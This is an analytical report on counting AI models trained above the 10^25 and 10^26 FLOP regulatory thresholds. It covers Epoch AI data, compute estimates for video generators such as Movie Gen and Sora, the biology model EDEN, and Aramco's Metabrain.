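A sample of 25 models is too small to prove that the mix changes with scale. If each model above 10^25 FLOP had the same 7-in-81 chance of being neither a language nor a vision-language model, the probability of finding none among 25 would be (74/81)^25, or about 10%. This is weak evidence of a real difference, and the calculation overstates it by treating the models as independent draws, when a handful of companies made most of them.

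There is better evidence that some non-language models go uncounted because their compute figures are missing. Rahman and colleagues separately listed 86 models that might exceed 10^23 FLOP but whose developers had not released enough detail to confirm it. Image generators, video generators and robotics systems made up a larger share of that list than of the confirmed one. Runway, for example, disclosed neither the data nor the hardware behind its video generator Gen-2. Similarly, three of the eight entries without a compute figure on the mid-2025 list are video generators. Counts that include only confirmed models will therefore tend to understate the number of media generators.

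The mix of model types has also changed before. The first two models above 10^23 FLOP were AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built to play Go and published in 2017. For about two years, every known model at that scale played games. Google's chatbot Meena followed in 2020, and then many more language models. By April 2024, Rahman and colleagues had found no further game-playing models above 10^23 FLOP. The dominance of language models therefore reflects where developers have recently spent their money.

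Only two models on the mid-2025 list, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, are above 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the three US state laws. Both are general language models. The case for including Claude Opus 4 is fairly weak, since Epoch thought its training compute was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

### Why published totals differ

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, reported about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, citing Epoch. The difference from the 33 on Epoch's list is mostly due to three models released in May 2025: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Google DeepMind's Veo 3.

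Kumar and Manning also counted two models above 10^26 FLOP. The mid-2025 list has two as well, but one of them, Claude Opus 4, was not yet out when Kumar and Manning made their count. Their two were presumably Grok-3, which Epoch AI describes as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP, and possibly GPT-4.5, for which Epoch's estimate has changed a lot.

A more important difference is whether a count includes models without compute figures. Epoch AI's online data explorer shows only models for which it has estimates to plot. Counting only the entries with a compute figure would cut the mid-2025 list from 33 models to 25 and remove every video generator. Depending on the tool, a reader could correctly cite Epoch for the claim that 9% of the models above 10^25 FLOP are video generators or for the claim that none are.

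Counts can also differ because Epoch has changed its definition of a notable model. Kumar and Manning, who based their forecasts on Epoch's notable models, describe a requirement of 1,000 citations, whereas Epoch's documentation now requires 5,000. This has made little difference at 10^25 FLOP so far, because training at that scale costs enough to make a model notable by itself, but that may not last. If 10^25 FLOP costs $7 million, as Heim and Koessler estimate, a model at the EU threshold would no longer meet Epoch's requirement of 1% of the most expensive model's training cost once that cost passed $700 million. Epoch warns that counts of notable models increasingly understate the true total as the frontier moves further past a fixed threshold.

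Epoch's 2026 benchmark table has separate rows for different releases and settings of the same model, including ten for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and six for GPT-5, so the approximately 30 rows with estimates above 10^25 FLOP describe only 12 models.

None of these totals is the number of models that the AI Act covers. Kumar and Manning note that the EU would not regulate a model available only in China, for example, and that its rules may not apply to models released before August 2025. They also think it unclear whether image and video generators count as general-purpose AI. If they don't, the three video generators would be excluded whatever their training compute. The Act could also apply to companies that modify someone else's model, which would make the number of covered models higher than any count of training runs.

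### The count in 2026

Epoch AI does not appear to have published a newer full list by October 2026. The nearest substitute is the table behind its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score for a language model's ability. The table includes training compute where Epoch has an estimate, and its newest entry dates from mid-June 2026.

Twelve models in the table have estimates above 10^25 FLOP. Nine were already on the 2025 list. The three new ones are:

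- Grok 4 from xAI, at 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP
- GPT-5 from OpenAI, at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP
- Qwen3-Max from Alibaba, at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP

All three are general language models graded Speculative. Adding them to the 2025 list gives a running total of 36 named models, 32 of which are general language models.

But the table also has less information about the older models. Of the 24 other models on the 2025 list, 13 are missing from the table, including all three video generators, and 11 are included without a figure for training compute. Epoch had estimates in 2025 for six of those 11 (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4) but never had any for the other five.

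The most likely explanation is that Epoch lost confidence in estimates based on test scores. Of the seven models whose 2025 figures came mainly from that method, four now have no figure, two have new ones, and GLM-4-Plus is not in the table. The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 3.6 × 10^25 to 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate for GPT-4.5 rose nearly sixfold, from 6.4 × 10^25 to 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, which is outside the fivefold error range Epoch gave for the method. The old GPT-4.5 estimate was between the European and American thresholds, and the new one is well above both.

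Three models in the 2026 table exceed 10^26 FLOP: Grok 4, GPT-4.5 (after an upward revision) and Grok-3 (revised down from 4.6 × 10^26 to 3.5 × 10^26). There are four if we count Claude Opus 4 based on its 2025 estimate, and again all are general language models.

The biggest gap in compute estimates is among the most capable models. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, 17 models have held the highest ECI score. Epoch has compute estimates for only two of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and both estimates are speculative. It has none for any 2026 model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI or Meta.

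The six models released in 2026 that have estimates are all below 10^25 FLOP. They come from DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Moonshot and Nvidia, which let anyone download their parameters. The largest estimate is 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 3% below the threshold. Epoch's figures generally cover pre-training, so a count that followed the EU's broader method could well put this model above 10^25. That would add another general language model to the models above the threshold.

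In 2025 Epoch inferred from performance that some models exceeded 10^25 FLOP. It included GPT-4.1 partly because it considered that model better than GPT-4.5. This reasoning now looks doubtful, because the two have almost identical ECI scores (137.5 and 137.6) and a newer model can match an older one with much less compute. GPT-5 scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 with about a sixth of the estimated compute, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores about the same as GPT-5 with a seventh of GPT-5's estimated compute. A high score in 2026 therefore can't establish that a model exceeded 10^25 FLOP.

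The developers' computing resources are better evidence, and many of the leading companies' 2026 models probably exceed 10^25 FLOP. But it is hard to know how many separate training runs these models represent. OpenAI released GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 between November 2025 and April 2026. They could come from five large runs, or from one or two with further training on top, which Epoch's counting rule would treat as one or two models.

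Many models could be missing from the public record. In 2025, Epoch AI extrapolated past trends and projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold, by the start of 2027. The public record includes only four. Developers may have held back from runs that size, but if the projection is even half right, most models above the threshold have no public compute estimate. The ECI covers only language models, so its table also cannot show whether any new video generator has passed 10^25 FLOP since mid-2025.

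## How close do models that are not language models come to 10^25 FLOP?

Video generators come closest, but the evidence that any of them has exceeded 10^25 FLOP is indirect. In biology, where developers do publish compute figures, a model announced in January 2026 reached about a fifth of 10^25 FLOP. In other fields, the known training runs are much smaller or no compute figures are available.

### The case for Sora and Veo

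Epoch AI lists Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3 for the same reasons. It puts the training compute of Movie Gen, a video generator Meta described in October 2024, at slightly under 10^25 FLOP. Users preferred the output of Sora and Veo 2 to Movie Gen's, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had more computing power than Meta. Epoch concludes that their models probably took more compute than Movie Gen, and so passed the threshold.

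The conclusion depends on Movie Gen being close to 10^25 FLOP, which is doubtful. *Movie Gen* (2024) gives the training schedule of Meta's 30-billion-parameter video model, so outsiders can calculate its training compute. Like a language model, it processes tokens, but each token covers a patch of 16 by 16 pixels over eight frames. A small still image is 256 tokens, and a 16-second clip at the model's highest training resolution is 73,728.

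The usual rule of 6 × parameters × tokens gives 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP for Movie Gen. This is too low because the rule leaves out most of the computation in attention, the step in which the model compares each token with every other token in the sequence. The amount per token grows with sequence length, so it is minor for short texts but large for long video clips. Based on the layer formulas in Epoch AI's documentation, attention adds roughly 12 × layers × width × sequence length FLOP per token, where width is how many numbers the model uses to represent a token. Movie Gen has 48 layers and a width of 6,144, so attention adds 12 × 48 × 6,144 × 73,728 = 2.6 × 10^11 FLOP per token in a high-resolution clip, compared with 1.8 × 10^11 from the parameters.

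| Training stage | Samples | Tokens per sample | From parameters (10^24 FLOP) | From attention (10^24 FLOP) | Total (10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resolution images | 1.94 billion | 256 | 0.09 | under 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Low-resolution video | 395 million | 8,192 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| High-resolution video | 74 million | 73,728 | 0.98 | 1.42 | 2.40 |
| All stages | | | 1.65 | 1.51 | 3.2 |

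The total is about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the threshold. This slightly overestimates the compute for these stages because some clips were shorter than 16 seconds. It leaves out fine-tuning and a smaller model that sharpens the picture, but these probably add little. Epoch's figure may cover more than this one run, such as Meta's other media models. Meta used up to 6,144 H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, that cluster would do 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days and 10^25 FLOP in about 48 days.

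If the lower figure is right, a rival model must have taken at least three times as much compute as Movie Gen to reach 10^25 FLOP.

It is also unclear whether viewers prefer Sora. Meta had evaluators compare pairs of clips and pick the better one or declare a tie, then subtracted the share of comparisons Movie Gen lost from the share it won. On overall quality, Movie Gen finished 8 points ahead of Sora, with a standard deviation of 5, so its modest lead could be partly chance. It was roughly level with Kling 1.5 (4 points ahead) and far ahead of the generators from Runway (35) and Luma (61). Meta couldn't run Sora, so it used clips that OpenAI had published and had presumably picked for quality. To compensate, Meta's staff picked the best of five Movie Gen clips for each prompt.

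Meta's result deserves less weight because Meta was judging its own product. Google's evidence for Veo 2 has the same problem, since its release materials relied on Google's own comparisons with competitors. The disagreement over Sora may also come from comparing different versions. Meta's evaluators saw OpenAI's early demonstration clips, whereas leaderboard users more likely saw Sora Turbo, which OpenAI released later.

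### Does better video take more compute?

Meta's tests on Movie Gen, its video model, give good reasons to expect a link between training compute and quality. Meta trained models of 5, 9, 17 and 30 billion parameters on budgets between 10^22 and 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP and worked out the best size for each budget. The results fell close to the scaling law for Llama 3, Meta's language model. Viewers also tended to prefer versions of Movie Gen with a lower loss. However, the scaling tests covered only the image stage and used 600 to 1,000 times less compute than the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

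The same paper has several examples of quality improving with little or no extra compute. Fine-tuning on a small set of hand-picked clips, with 512 chips, put the finished model 35 points ahead of the version before fine-tuning. In tests on a 5-billion-parameter version, replacing a standard video architecture with one based on Llama 3 gained 19 points, and changing the training objective gained 17. By comparison, extending the high-resolution stage from 26,400 to 37,000 steps gained 0.4 points, and extending it from 54,000 to 59,000 gained 6. A company with better methods could therefore beat Movie Gen comfortably without using more compute.

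Release dates make it more likely that Sora exceeded 10^25 FLOP, but less likely that Veo did. OpenAI showed Sora several months before Meta published Movie Gen, so OpenAI probably had less efficient methods and needed more compute for the same quality. Veo 2 and Veo 3 came out after Movie Gen and could use newer methods, which may have reached the same quality with less compute. Epoch declined to estimate the compute of Gemini 2.0 Pro from test scores for this reason, and the same caution should apply to Veo.

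OpenAI and Google DeepMind could certainly have paid for training runs of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP on H100s would cost about $14 million, or 0.3% of that. OpenAI could have spent ten times as much on Sora, or a tenth as much, without it standing out in its accounts, so a company's wealth is very little help in judging whether a particular model crossed the threshold.

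In the same breakdown, Epoch AI directly estimates that the final training run of Sora Turbo took 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, with a 10% chance that the true figure is lower and a 10% chance that it is higher. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is 10^25, so if the uncertainty is symmetrical on that scale, there is about a one in two chance that Sora Turbo exceeded the threshold. The range for GPT-4o in the same table is much narrower, at 10^25 to 5 × 10^25, and almost entirely above the threshold. If OpenAI trained Turbo as a cheaper version of the original Sora, the original may have taken more compute.

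Sora seems about as likely as not to have exceeded 10^25 FLOP, so it shouldn't be counted among the models known to have done so. The case for Veo 2 and Veo 3 is slightly stronger, mainly because no published test contradicts Epoch on how viewers rated them, but there is no compute range for either model.

The time since Movie Gen is stronger evidence that some video generator has now crossed 10^25 FLOP. Movie Gen's 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP dates from October 2024. If the largest video runs doubled each year after that, they would have reached 1.3 × 10^25 by October 2026. At the fourfold yearly growth that Heim and Koessler reported for notable models, they would have passed the threshold around August 2025 and reached 5 × 10^25 by now. Nobody has shown that video runs grew at either rate, but doubling each year is a modest assumption.

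### Kling, Seedance and Nvidia's Cosmos

Epoch AI thought two video generators, Kling and Seedance, were probably below the threshold but couldn't rule out that they exceeded it. In Meta's 2024 comparison, Kling 1.5 was level with Movie Gen overall, with more movement in its clips but less realism. If Kuaishou's methods were about as efficient as Meta's, Kling 1.5 took something like 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Later versions could be well above that.

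Seedance is harder to classify because ByteDance is a much larger developer, and its language model Doubao-pro is already on Epoch's list. Epoch listed Veo because its output is good and its developer has plenty of hardware, and both are true of Seedance. Google has more chips than ByteDance, which may be why Epoch treated the two models differently, but a 10^25 FLOP training run needs only a small part of either company's supply.

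Nvidia has since become a serious developer of video models. Its Cosmos world models predict how a scene will change and are intended mainly for training robots and self-driving cars. For the first generation, described in *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), Nvidia collected about 20 million hours of raw video and cut it down to roughly 100 million clips for pre-training. Training a model of Movie Gen's size at Movie Gen's highest resolution would take about 3.3 × 10^16 FLOP per clip, so it would reach 10^25 FLOP after about three passes through 100 million clips. Meta made more than four passes in Movie Gen's low-resolution stage.

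However, a dataset only shows how much compute training could have used. Shorter clips, smaller models and stronger compression would all reduce the total. Chip counts are more direct evidence. At 40% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP takes about 290,000 H100-days, for example 10,000 H100s running for 29 days. But Nvidia trained two kinds of Cosmos model, in several sizes, so multiplying the whole cluster by the length of the project gives the compute for the whole family. Each model could be below the threshold even if that total is above it.

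If Veo 3 belongs above 10^25 FLOP because of its quality and its developer's resources, as Epoch reasoned in 2025, then so does the third generation of Cosmos. In *Cosmos 3* (2026), Nvidia reports that its model scored 80.0 for making video from text, compared with 79.1 for Google's Veo 3.1, and 82.8 for animating a still image, compared with Veo 3.1's 82.6. Nvidia is also on Epoch's list of companies with enough hardware.

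That reasoning is weak, because in the same table Wan2.2, a video model that anyone can download, scored 78.0 and 81.3, close behind both. When three developers' models are within two points of each other, the scores can't be used to tell a training run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP from one of 3 × 10^25. Benchmark scores also may not match what viewers think, since Meta found that the common automated measures of video quality did not track human ratings.

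Cosmos 3 is also difficult to classify. It answers questions about text and pictures, generates images, video and sound, and predicts the movements of robots. Its larger version scored 73.7 on general reasoning, compared with 77.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, it would be a poor example of a narrow video generator above the threshold, however lawyers classify models that produce only video.

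### Why no image generator is on the list

Image generators process much less data per example than video generators. Movie Gen's method of dividing up pictures turns a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image into 4,096 tokens, and the 16-second clip into 18 times as many. A 30-billion-parameter model would have to train on about 12.5 billion such images to reach 10^25 FLOP. Meta had around a billion captioned images, so the model would need about a dozen passes through them. Movie Gen's image stage, which used a lower resolution, took less than 10^23 FLOP.

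According to Stability AI, training Stable Diffusion 3 took less than 10^23 FLOP, which is less than 1% of the threshold. Epoch AI assumed that any image generator with worse output released within a year of it used less compute. For better models, Epoch considered who had developed them. For example, Recraft V3 ranked near the top in mid-2025, but Epoch judged that its developer was unlikely to have the resources for a training run above 10^25 FLOP.

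This is better evidence than Epoch has for video. If a small company can make one of the best image generators in the world, that quality clearly doesn't require a training run of 10^25 FLOP. A large company could still have done one. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues thought that several image and video products, including DALL-E and Midjourney, might be near the frontier of compute, but the products' developers had not published the details needed to check.

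Large developers have since started adding image generation to their general models, which blurs the line between language models and image models. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o, and Epoch AI allows that later updates to that model, including the image generator, may have used anywhere from 1% to 100% of its original training compute. The name of Gemini 3 Pro Image, the strongest closed image model in Nvidia's comparison, suggests that Google built it on a general Gemini model. The training compute of such an image generator includes that of the language model it is built on. Under Epoch's rule about fine-tuned versions, it would not count as a separate model, so it could have taken far more than 10^25 FLOP to train without adding to the number of image models on the list.

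### Biology

The largest biology models are a kind of language model, trained on protein or DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. Specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape, use less compute. Epoch AI found that the top protein language models use about ten times more training compute than the top specialised ones.

The largest training run with a developer's compute figure that can be checked here is for EDEN, a family of DNA models that Basecamp Research announced in January 2026. The company says its largest version took 1.95 × 10^24 FLOP on 1,008 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models*, the paper on EDEN, gives 28 billion parameters and 9.7 trillion tokens of DNA. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that comes to 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, 16% below the company's figure,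 and attention could account for the difference. At the company's figure, the run would take about 57 days on those chips at 40% utilisation, which is believable.

EDEN's training compute is therefore about a fifth of the threshold. Basecamp calls it "comparable in scale to GPT-4 class models", which is generous, because Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is about eleven times higher. Basecamp claims only that EDEN is one of the largest biology models. Evo 2, which is also a DNA model, and the protein model ESM3 are obvious rivals in size.

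Other large biology models are further away:

- xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from Tsinghua University and the company BioMap, took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. That is 17 times below the threshold.
- ESMC 6B, a protein model, took 2.37 × 10^23 FLOP, according to AlphaNeural's *ESMC 6B*, a copy of the developer's description. Biohub (2026) released it on 27 May 2026. It is 42 times below.

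The date when biology models would cross 10^25 FLOP depends on the assumed growth rate. In early 2024, Epoch AI reported that training compute for biological sequence models had grown eight to ten times a year over six years. When Villalobos and Atanasov announced Epoch's expanded biology data in 2025, they described rapid scaling from 2017 to 2021 and then a relative slowdown. Epoch AI estimates that compute has grown 3.7 times a year for protein and DNA language models since about May 2021 (uncertainty interval 2.0 to 6.0), and 2.2 times a year for specialised models since about May 2022.

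EDEN's training compute is a factor of 5.1 below 10^25 FLOP. If training compute grows 3.7-fold a year, closing that gap takes ln 5.1 / ln 3.7 = 1.25 years from January 2026. The table repeats the calculation for other growth rates. The row for specialised models assumes that the largest one used a tenth of EDEN's training compute.

| Growth assumption | Growth per year | Crosses 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
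| Protein and DNA language models, top of the interval | 6.0× | December 2026 |
| Protein and DNA language models, central estimate | 3.7× | April 2027 |
| Protein and DNA language models, bottom of the interval | 2.0× | May 2028 |
| Pace from xTrimoPGLM-100B to EDEN | 1.6× | Mid-2029 |
| Specialised models, central estimate | 2.2× | Early 2031 |

The 1.6× row is a crude check because it comes from two models. xTrimoPGLM-100B finished training in June 2023, and EDEN appeared two and a half years later with only 3.25 times the compute. xTrimoPGLM-100B was unusually large for its time, which makes growth since then look slow. Still, the row is a reason not to rely on the central estimate, which Epoch AI based on just 18 models. The estimate also changes with the choice of models. Counting only the largest model at each date gives growth of 4.0 times a year, and counting the top ten gives 2.7.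 However, a model trained with twice EDEN's compute would bring the central date forward by about six months.

Sometime between 2027 and 2029 seems a reasonable guess for the first biology model above 10^25 FLOP, if developers keep scaling. They might not.

People usually cite a shortage of data as the obstacle. Epoch AI estimated in early 2024 that public databases held about 7 billion distinct protein sequences, ten times more than the best models had used. The main public collection of DNA sequences had grown by 31% in a year, much more slowly than training compute. But EDEN partly avoided this limit because Basecamp gathered its own DNA data from more than a million newly discovered species. Epoch estimated that a typical 10^25 FLOP model trains on around ten trillion tokens, and EDEN had 9.7 trillion. Basecamp could cross the threshold by training a model six times larger, with about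 170 billion parameters, on the data it already has.

In March, Basecamp Research (2026) announced a project to expand known genetic diversity a hundredfold in under two years, with DNA from over 100 million new species. This is a goal stated in a press release, and the number of new species does not show how much of the data will be useful for training. But if the project delivers even a tenth of its target, a lack of data will not keep biology models below 10^25 FLOP.

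On the same assumptions as for Sora, EDEN's training run would cost about $2.7 million, and a run at the 10^25 FLOP threshold would cost about $14 million. That is a lot for a university but not for Google DeepMind or Meta, which regularly train other models with ten or a hundred times more compute than their protein models. So far, these companies have chosen not to spend that much on training a biology model.

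The most likely reason for developers to stop scaling is that larger models may not be worth it. ESMC used an eighth of EDEN's compute, and its developers describe it as state of the art in protein modelling. They also made ESMFold2, which predicts protein structures, by training on top of the finished ESMC model, which takes far less compute than another large run. DNA models may benefit more from scale than protein models do. Basecamp says its models improved sharply as the data grew, and the EDEN paper found that a standard Llama-style design kept improving with size more than the alternatives did. Basecamp is promoting its own products, so independent tests would help.

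A developer that wanted a large model with biological knowledge might also train a general language model partly on biological data. Epoch AI pointed out that the training data for a 10^25 FLOP language model could include every known protein sequence and still be mostly text. Such a model would be recorded as another general language model.

### Games, sound, robots and weather

Extrapolating training compute can give badly wrong forecasts, as it would have for game-playing models. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero took over ten times more compute than any model before them. If the training compute of game-playing models had then grown fourfold a year, it would have passed 10^25 FLOP in early 2021. But as of April 2024, Rahman and colleagues knew of no later game-playing model that used even 10^23 FLOP. A lack of data can't have been the reason, because AlphaGo Zero generated its own by playing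 against itself. DeepMind had beaten the best human players, and the money went into language models. Biology companies have more reason to keep increasing compute, since they can sell what their models help them discover, but that growth will also stop if nobody wants to fund it.

Speech and music models have a more basic limitation, which is that audio contains far fewer tokens than video. Cosmos 3 represents a second of audio with 25 tokens, while Movie Gen's high-resolution clips have more than 4,600 tokens per second. At 25 tokens per second, a 30-billion-parameter model would have to process about 600 million hours of audio to reach 10^25 FLOP, which is 30 times the length of Nvidia's whole video collection. A developer could use more tokens per second or a bigger model, but there is little reason to expect a purely audio model at this scale soon.

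Less public information is available on actual audio training runs. At least one audio model was probably among the seven non-text models that Rahman and colleagues counted above 10^23 FLOP in April 2024. If so, its training compute was within a factor of 100 of the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

Robotics developers are short of data because robots learn from sequences of observations and actions, which are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous to collect in the real world. This shortage should keep models trained only on robot data small. Nvidia gets around it by pre-training a world model on ordinary video, then training it further on a much smaller set of robot recordings. A version of Cosmos 3 trained this way to control a robot scored 39.7 in Nvidia's tests, against 28.1 for π0.5, a specialised rival.

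Epoch AI includes a base model's pre-training in the training compute of models built from it, so a robot controller built from a world model that took 10^25 FLOP would also exceed 10^25, even if the robot-specific training added very little. Robotics could therefore cross the threshold at the same time as video, without anyone collecting more robot data, but Epoch would not list the controller separately.

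The evidence is least certain for weather and physical science models. Epoch doesn't mention either field in describing its 2025 search, so the absence of a weather model from the list is weaker evidence than the absence of a biology model. Self-driving systems and the recommendation models inside large websites are similarly uncertain, since their developers have no need to announce them.

The table ranks the fields by how close a large training run with a public compute figure comes to 10^25 FLOP. Video is closest, even without Sora and Veo, whose compute is only inferred.

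| Rank | Field | Run with a public figure | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Times below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Video | Movie Gen | October 2024 | 3.2 × 10^24 from its training schedule (Epoch: slightly under 10^25) | 3 (Epoch: just over 1) |
| 2 | Biology | EDEN | January 2026 | 1.95 × 10^24 | 5 |
| 3 (tied) | Games | AlphaGo Master, AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | Above 10^23 | Under 100 |
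| 3 (tied) | Speech and music | Not named | By April 2024 | Above 10^23 | Under 100 |
| 5 | Images | Stable Diffusion 3 | 2024 | Below 10^23 | Over 100 |
| Unranked | Robotics | None | | | |
| Unranked | Weather and physical science | None | | | |

The order below biology is uncertain. Stable Diffusion 3 is a 2024 model from a fairly small company, and the leading image generators of 2026 could easily have used more compute than AlphaGo Zero. Biology is not far behind video, since EDEN's training run used more than half as much compute as Movie Gen's. But the companies behind the best-known video generators already have language models above 10^25 FLOP and could move chips to video at any time, while the company behind the best-documented large biology run would need five times the compute of its largest run so far to reach that level.

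## How many of the language models above the line are specialised or behind the frontier?

Thirty of the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list are language models, so if the 10^25 FLOP threshold includes too many models, most of the excess comes from these. Only one of the 30, Aramco Metabrain, is specialised, and it may not exceed the threshold. Many more are behind the frontier. Of the 20 with a score for general ability, 11 trailed the leader by a wide margin at the end of May 2025, and all 20 did by April 2026.

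### Aramco Metabrain

Amin Nasser, Aramco's chief executive, presented Metabrain on 4 March 2024 at LEAP, a technology conference in Riyadh. Aramco's announcement, carried by Zawya (2024), describes it as an "industrial-grade generative AI model" based on 90 years of company data. According to Middle East AI News' *World's largest industrial LLM revealed!*, Aramco wanted the model to analyse drilling plans and geological data, compare the time and cost of past wells, and recommend options for new ones. Aramco also planned to use Metabrain to forecast prices and market conditions for refined products. Fortune (2024) reported that it could predict output and drilling speeds.

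Metabrain is specialised more in its purpose than in its data. Middle East AI News describes the training data as a mix of public and internal material, and the planned forecasts were to cover geopolitics. Such a model can probably do much of what a chatbot does.

The entry in *Compute-intensive models* uses the usual formula, multiplying 6 by 250 billion parameters and 7 trillion tokens to get 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which rounds to the estimate of 1.1 × 10^25. Both inputs come from a trade press article, *Saudi Aramco unveils industry's first generative AI model* (Nadig, 2024). The entry lists no training hardware, so the result can't be checked against a hardware-based estimate.

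The estimate is only 5% above the threshold. It would fall below 10^25 if Aramco had used fewer than 6.67 trillion tokens or fewer than 238 billion parameters. Rounding alone could account for the excess, since 6.5 trillion tokens rounded up to "seven trillion" would give only 9.75 × 10^24 FLOP.

There are larger doubts about what the two numbers mean. Nadig wrote "seven trillion data points", which Epoch treated as tokens. Middle East AI News does say tokens, but Aramco also uses "data points" for data from its facilities. In a 2025 speech, its technology chief said that the company collects information from 10 billion data points across its facilities every day (Al-Khowaiter (2025), in *Remarks by Ahmad O. Al-Khowaiter at LEAP 2025*). At that rate, seven trillion would be 700 days of readings. If Metabrain were a mixture-of-experts model with a quarter of its parameters active, training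 would have taken about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

The hardware required is another reason for doubt. A run of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 307,000 H100-days at 40% utilisation, which is 5,000 chips for two months or 1,000 chips for ten. Inflection AI used 5,000 H100s for Inflection-2, a run of almost the same size. Aramco owns several Nvidia SuperPODs, which are large ready-made clusters, but it announced only in September 2024 that the latest was going live, according to AramcoLife's *Al-Khowaiter highlights Aramco's first industrial large language model at global AI conference*. That was six months after the model's launch, so that cluster can't have trained the original model. Aramco could have used older machines or rented chips.

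By the 2025 speech, Aramco was using a 70-billion-parameter version of Metabrain in its business. If Aramco trained it on the same seven trillion tokens, training took 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the threshold. This suggests that the training compute of the version in daily use was below 10^25 FLOP. The 250-billion-parameter version may still have existed, since companies often replace a large model with a smaller one that is cheaper to run.

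Epoch grades its figure "Likely", but the central estimate is so close to the threshold that the odds that Metabrain exceeded it are roughly even. The missing hardware details and the switch to a smaller model lower those odds to somewhat below even.

A later version of Aramco's model could exceed 10^25 FLOP. Aramco had promised a model with one trillion parameters by the end of 2024, but Al-Khowaiter said in 2025 that it was still in development. Training it on seven trillion tokens would take 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP if it used every parameter for each token, and 4.2 × 10^24 if it used only a tenth of them. Epoch AI's estimates for other models of that size fall on both sides of the threshold, with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and 3.0 × 10^24 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.

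Epoch's database lists Metabrain as unreleased, but Aramco may not keep all of its AI work in-house. Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* reports that Aramco has put AI, computing and digital assets into Humain, a Saudi AI company that sells to other businesses. It isn't clear whether Metabrain is among those assets.

### Why there are so few other specialists

No other model on the list is specialised, and there are no obvious candidates just below the threshold either. In *Compute-intensive models*, 14 entries have estimates between 6 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Thirteen are language models for general use, such as Llama 3.1 70B and Google's PaLM 2. One of these, Telechat2-115B, comes from outside the usual AI companies. China Telecom trained it on 10 trillion tokens, using 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The fourteenth is a version of Nvidia's Cosmos for robots and self-driving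 cars, at 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch got that figure by assuming that this version took a fifth of the compute Nvidia spent on the whole family.

Epoch estimates that Alibaba used 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train Qwen3-Coder and 1.1 × 10^24 to train Qwen2.5-Coder, about a sixth and a ninth of the threshold. These coding models fall short even though coding seems the most likely field for a large specialist model, since demand is high and data is plentiful. The list includes no language model for law or medicine.

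A specialist model still needs to understand ordinary language, and learning that takes most of the compute. It is much cheaper to start from a finished general model and train it a little further. Two entries in the database show how much cheaper:

- Nvidia tuned Llama 3.1 70B to follow instructions better in 96 hours on a single H100. That took about 10^20 FLOP, one part in 77,000 of the compute Meta had already spent.
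- AI Singapore adapted the same model to make SEA-LION v3, training it further on 200 billion tokens. That took about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1% of the original run.

The oil industry has done this too. Aramco's American arm paid for the Energy Large Language Model, which a software company made by tuning Meta's Llama 3.3 on the Society of Petroleum Engineers' technical library, according to JPT, the society's magazine. Its versions range from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Epoch estimates that training Llama 3.3 70B took 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP, so even the largest version is probably below the threshold.

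Tuned models like these don't add to the list of 33, because Epoch doesn't count versions of an existing model separately. The wider database does list SEA-LION v3 and Nvidia's tuned Llama separately, and each entry includes the full compute of the underlying Llama model. Both are below 10^25 FLOP, but if their developers had started from Llama 3.1 405B, the database would show two more models above the threshold, one of them built for the languages of a single region.

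Many specialised products above the threshold are probably versions of general models. OpenAI's coding models GPT-5.1 Codex, GPT-5.2 Codex and GPT-5.3 Codex share their numbering with its general models, and OpenAI presumably made them by training those models further. Epoch has no compute figures for the Codex models.

"Specialised" can also be misleading, because a model sold for programming may still have strong general ability. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 155.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a measure of general ability. That was the highest score in Epoch AI's table when the model came out in February 2026, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 155.6.

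It makes more sense to class GPT-4.1, which is on the list of 33, as a general model. Epoch describes it as optimised for coding, but it has almost the same ECI score as GPT-4.5, which is a general model. Counting GPT-4.1 as a specialist would bring the total to two of the 30 language models, or 7%.

### Behind the frontier by compute

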